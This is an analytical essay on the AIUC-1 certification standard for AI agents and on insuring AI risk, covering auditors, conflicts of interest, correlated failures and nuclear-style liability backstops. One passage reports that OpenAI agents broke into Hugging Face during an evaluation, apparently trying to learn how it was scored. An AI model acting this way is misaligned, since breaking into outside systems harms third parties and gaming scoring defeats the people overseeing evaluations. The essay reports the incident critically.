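AIUC-1 has spread fastest among companies that sell AI products to other businesses. By August 2026, according to KPMG, certified companies included Fin, the legal AI company Harvey, and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable. KPMG was the first of the Big Four accountancy firms to get a certificate. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine, which makes accounting software, followed in November. Companies buy certification and insurance separately, so a certified agent isn't necessarily insured.

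The group of security leaders who advise on the standard has also grown, from more than 60 in February to more than 250 in August. KPMG said it would join the group, so it will help shape a standard that its own product has to meet.

More firms can now do the audits. Coalfire (2026), a cybersecurity company, received provisional accreditation in May. Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November and also lists BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as auditors. BSI, the British standards organisation, offers the part of the audit covering a company's policies and operations, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

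In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that promotes good security practice, agreed to list AIUC-1 certificates in STAR, its public registry of cloud and AI providers. This makes the certificates easier for buyers to find. The alliance also contributed to the standard, so its agreement to list them isn't a fully independent endorsement.

In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, launched a joint certification. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported that they call it the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). SOC 2, whose rules the AICPA sets, is an independent report on a company's data security controls. Business customers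 often require a SOC 2 report before they buy software, so the joint certification could bring AIUC-1 to many companies that would not have looked for a separate AI certificate.

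## What are the strongest objections, and how well are they answered?

Dattani and his co-founders have reasonable answers to the objections about small losses that fall on AIUC's own customers. Their answers are weaker on disasters and harm to outsiders, where a market for certificates and insurance would need a lot of legal support.

### AIUC's conflict of interest

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and earns money from the insurance. According to Zeltser, the security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser, like Labenz, compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies. He sees a similar problem with the outside auditors, because the vendor picks the auditor and audit firms compete for repeat business. Promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

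Dattani answers that bad certificates cost AIUC money because they reduce the insurance profits its pay depends on. Mindgard says media reports name Beazley as one of the insurers that pay the claims, but it doesn't identify the reports.

AIUC does have more at stake than a rating agency, but how much more depends on what it earns from each side of the business. Here is a made-up example, with a certification fee in the range that Kvist confirmed:

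- AIUC certifies 50 agents at $100,000 each, which brings in $5 million a year.
- It arranges insurance for 20 of them and earns $40,000 on each policy in a year without large losses, or $800,000 in total.
- One careless certificate leads to a $5 million claim. The insurers pay the $5 million and AIUC loses its $800,000, but it keeps the $5 million in certification fees.

Suppose AIUC thinks an agent has a 10% chance of causing such a claim. Certifying it would cost AIUC $80,000 on average and bring in a $100,000 fee. The fee would arrive immediately, while the claim might come much later. Different numbers could reverse the result, and the example leaves out Kvist's point that insurers would drop AIUC after large losses. Still, a share in the insurance profits doesn't automatically outweigh the fees.

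A bigger gap in Dattani's answer is that companies can buy a certificate without buying insurance. If an uninsured agent fails, AIUC's insurance income doesn't change. Only its reputation suffers, and Kvist himself thinks reputation was not enough to keep Moody's honest. Car crash ratings avoid this problem because insurers fund IIHS, so a carmaker with a bad rating can't take its fees to a more lenient tester.

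*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law & AI, argues for relying on insurers instead of hired auditors. It criticises proposals in which the government licenses private organisations to certify AI developers. A bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire such organisations, and Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five of them. Developers would typically choose and pay their own certifier, which would give the certifier a reason to be lenient. The institute proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated the risk.

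This supports Dattani's case for insurance but not the way AIUC has set it up, because AIUC judges the risk and other companies supply the capital. The insurers could fix part of the problem by checking AIUC's work themselves. They could also require AIUC to repay its certification fee when a certified agent causes a large loss.

### What a certificate leaves out

According to Zeltser, the vendor chooses which agent is audited and which tools, data flows and settings the audit covers. A bank might buy a support agent that can move money when the auditor saw a version that could only answer questions. Zeltser tells buyers to check that the report lists specific tools and model versions. If the report refers only to "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer is using. He also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety requirements.

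A separate problem is that attackers can change their methods after the test. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nicholas Carlini and others, makes this point, and Labenz put it to the founders. Kvist pointed to AIUC's quarterly retests and said that cybersecurity has always worked this way, since anyone can breach any system with enough effort.

His reply works better for accidents than for attacks. If an agent's failure rate on some kind of request falls from 25% to 2.5%, as in Kvist's best cases, a customer who makes that request once is ten times less likely to get a bad result. But an attacker who can try 100 times still has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once without learning from the failures, and one who adapts should do better.

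For this reason, the most useful safeguards are those that still work after an attacker has fooled the agent, such as a cap on refunds. They probably help more than another few thousand test prompts would.

Quarterly testing also leaves gaps. A vendor that changes its model the day after a test could run the new version for three months before AIUC tests it. Mindgard adds that AIUC has published no procedure for handling a certified agent that fails a quarterly test, so a buyer can't assume that an agent with a current certificate passed its latest test.

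AIUC also points to disclosure, which is a good answer for a bank whose security team will read the whole report. Disclosure is less useful to a small business that wanted a certificate to avoid having to investigate the agent itself.

### When every policy pays out at once

Insurance normally works because policyholders have accidents at different times, but AI agents may fail at the same time because many of them run on the same few models. Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies of $10 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in any year. The expected loss is 100 × 1% × $10 million, or $10 million a year. The table compares what happens if the agents fail independently and if a flaw in a shared model makes them all fail together.

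| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss a year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of losing more than $50 million in a year | About 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 100 |
| Loss if the flaw appears | Does not apply | $1 billion |

An insurer with $50 million set aside is fairly safe in the first case. In the second, it would probably go years without a claim and then owe 100 years of expected losses at once. Spreading its policies evenly over four models would cut the loss from one flaw to $250 million, but a flaw in at least one of the four would then turn up in about 4% of years. AIUC's own tests could add to the problem, since a type of failure they miss could be present in every agent it certifies.

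Kevin Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, told the *Financial Times* that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, quotes him and describes how insurers are reacting. More than 60 of them applied in 2026 to exclude AI from future policies, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG got permission to use AI exclusions but said it had no current plans to use them.

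The exclusions partly support Dattani's argument. They make clear that AI losses aren't covered where policies used to be silent, and a company that loses its AI cover has a reason to buy a separate policy. But specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS. Even OpenAI's cover, reportedly up to $300 million, is far less than the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a single copyright case.

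Another objection is that a model's developer, which is in the best position to fix a flaw in the model, might pay very little of the loss the flaw causes. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers have similar terms. If a flaw makes 100 agents fail, most of the loss falls on the companies that built or used those agents, and on their insurers.

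### The nuclear model

The founders would handle catastrophic losses by copying the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 American law on liability for nuclear accidents. As Kvist described it to The Cognitive Revolution, plant operators must buy insurance and are liable even if a supplier caused the accident. Their liability stops at about $15 billion, and he said the government pays for any damage above that. Insurers therefore have a reason to check the plants even though they couldn't pay for the worst accident. Replying to readers of their 2025 essay, the founders suggested that private insurers cover the first $10 billion or more of losses from an AI disaster. They agreed that insurance can't deal with existential losses.

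Kvist makes the government's promise sound firmer than it is. If the insurance and the other funds under the act run out, Congress decides how to find more money.

The founders' essay also wrongly says that private insurance paid the full cost of cleaning up Three Mile Island. In 1982 the US government's audit office (GAO) reported in *The Cleanup Effort at Three Mile Island* that the plant's owner, General Public Utilities, still needed $656 million for the work. The owner had no cleanup money apart from the insurance. GAO also describes a proposal by Pennsylvania's governor to share the cost among the owner and its customers, other utilities, the federal government and two states. The reactor's manufacturer agreed to rebates of up to $37 million, which the owner said would go towards the cleanup, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court*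 (1983). By 1990 the partial cleanup had cost $970 million, according to Wald's *After the Meltdown, Lessons From a Cleanup* (1990).

The founders may have confused the cost of harm to people and property outside the plant, which Price-Anderson covers, with the cost of the cleanup inside it. After the accident, nuclear regulators added a rule that now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site. So the accident is better evidence that private cover was too small and that a regulator had to require more.

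A government backstop can also weaken the incentive that Dattani cares about. In the example with 100 policies and a shared flaw, suppose the government pays all losses above $200 million. The insurer's expected loss falls from $10 million a year to $2 million, and taxpayers take on the other $8 million. Unless the government charges for its share, premiums will reflect only a fifth of the risk.

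CSIS supports a backstop for AI but thinks the nuclear comparison is limited, because America has roughly a hundred commercial reactors in known places under one regulator, while thousands of unrelated companies use AI models. CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop in stages, starting with a national database of AI incidents, because insurers can't price losses without records of them. It also wants governments to license private organisations to verify AI systems. The Institute for Law & AI's objection applies if developers choose and pay those organisations.

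*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is more optimistic about private cover. It argues that insurers could offer policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates on data, standards and catastrophe models. For the worst risks, such as loss of control over an AI system, it suggests a mutual owned by the developers, government backstops, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds would bring in more capital, but investors would still need some estimate of how likely the disaster is.

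The most careful treatment of when insurance reduces harm is *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) by Trout, who is at AIUC. He weighs moral hazard against the extra care that insurers demand, and finds that insurers can do the most good with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the customer. They can add much less with small risks and faulty products, because customers already punish companies for those.

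This is awkward for AIUC, which has started by insuring against faulty products and fairly small risks. Trout also goes further than the founders usually do, arguing that the market is unlikely to produce the right kind of insurance for frontier AI by itself and suggesting that the law require it. Ideally, he would have one specialised insurer or mutual cover the few major developers for catastrophes, and he wouldn't let a developer meet the requirement with a pure captive. Trout thanks Dattani for comments, and a mandate could bring AIUC business, but he probably didn't write the paper to promote the company, since he argues that insurance helps least in AIUC's current market.

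### Harm to people who never bought the agent

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored. (Dattani was on METR's board when he wrote his article with Trout and Kvist, as Trout and colleagues disclose.)

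Customer demand for certificates would probably not have prevented this, because it happened in a test, not in a product that a customer was considering buying. A company could have a certified support bot while its researchers ran a badly isolated experiment. Buyers would mostly ask whether the bot protects their own data. AIUC-1's requirements concerning society mention cyberattacks, but only as a form of misuse.

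Dattani's idea of auditing whether model developers run the safety tests they promise comes closer. After Hugging Face, such an audit would also have to check how developers contain their agents during the tests. This would fill a gap. As an article in Fortune (2026) pointed out, outsiders have no independent way to tell a frontier developer with excellent safety from a mediocre one. But a developer would need a reason to agree to the audit, and its customers may not provide one.

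Liability law could give developers a financial reason to prevent harm. Suppose better isolation would cost a developer $3 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $50 million break-in from 10% to 2%. It would prevent $4 million of expected harm a year, which is more than it costs. But if victims have to prove carelessness and recover only half their losses on average, the developer saves just $2 million and has no financial reason to act. If the developer must pay for the whole loss regardless of fault, it saves the full $4 million and should pay for the isolation. Trout finds that no-fault liability fits well with using insurers as regulators.

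Liability alone wouldn't be enough for a disaster that costs more than the developer owns, so Trout also wants compulsory insurance. Dattani seems open to this. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the riskiest deployments, and those that impose costs on outsiders, "really should be insured", and noted that the law often requires insurance for cars and houses. An insurer that had to pay for a break-in would want to know how the agents were isolated before the test began.
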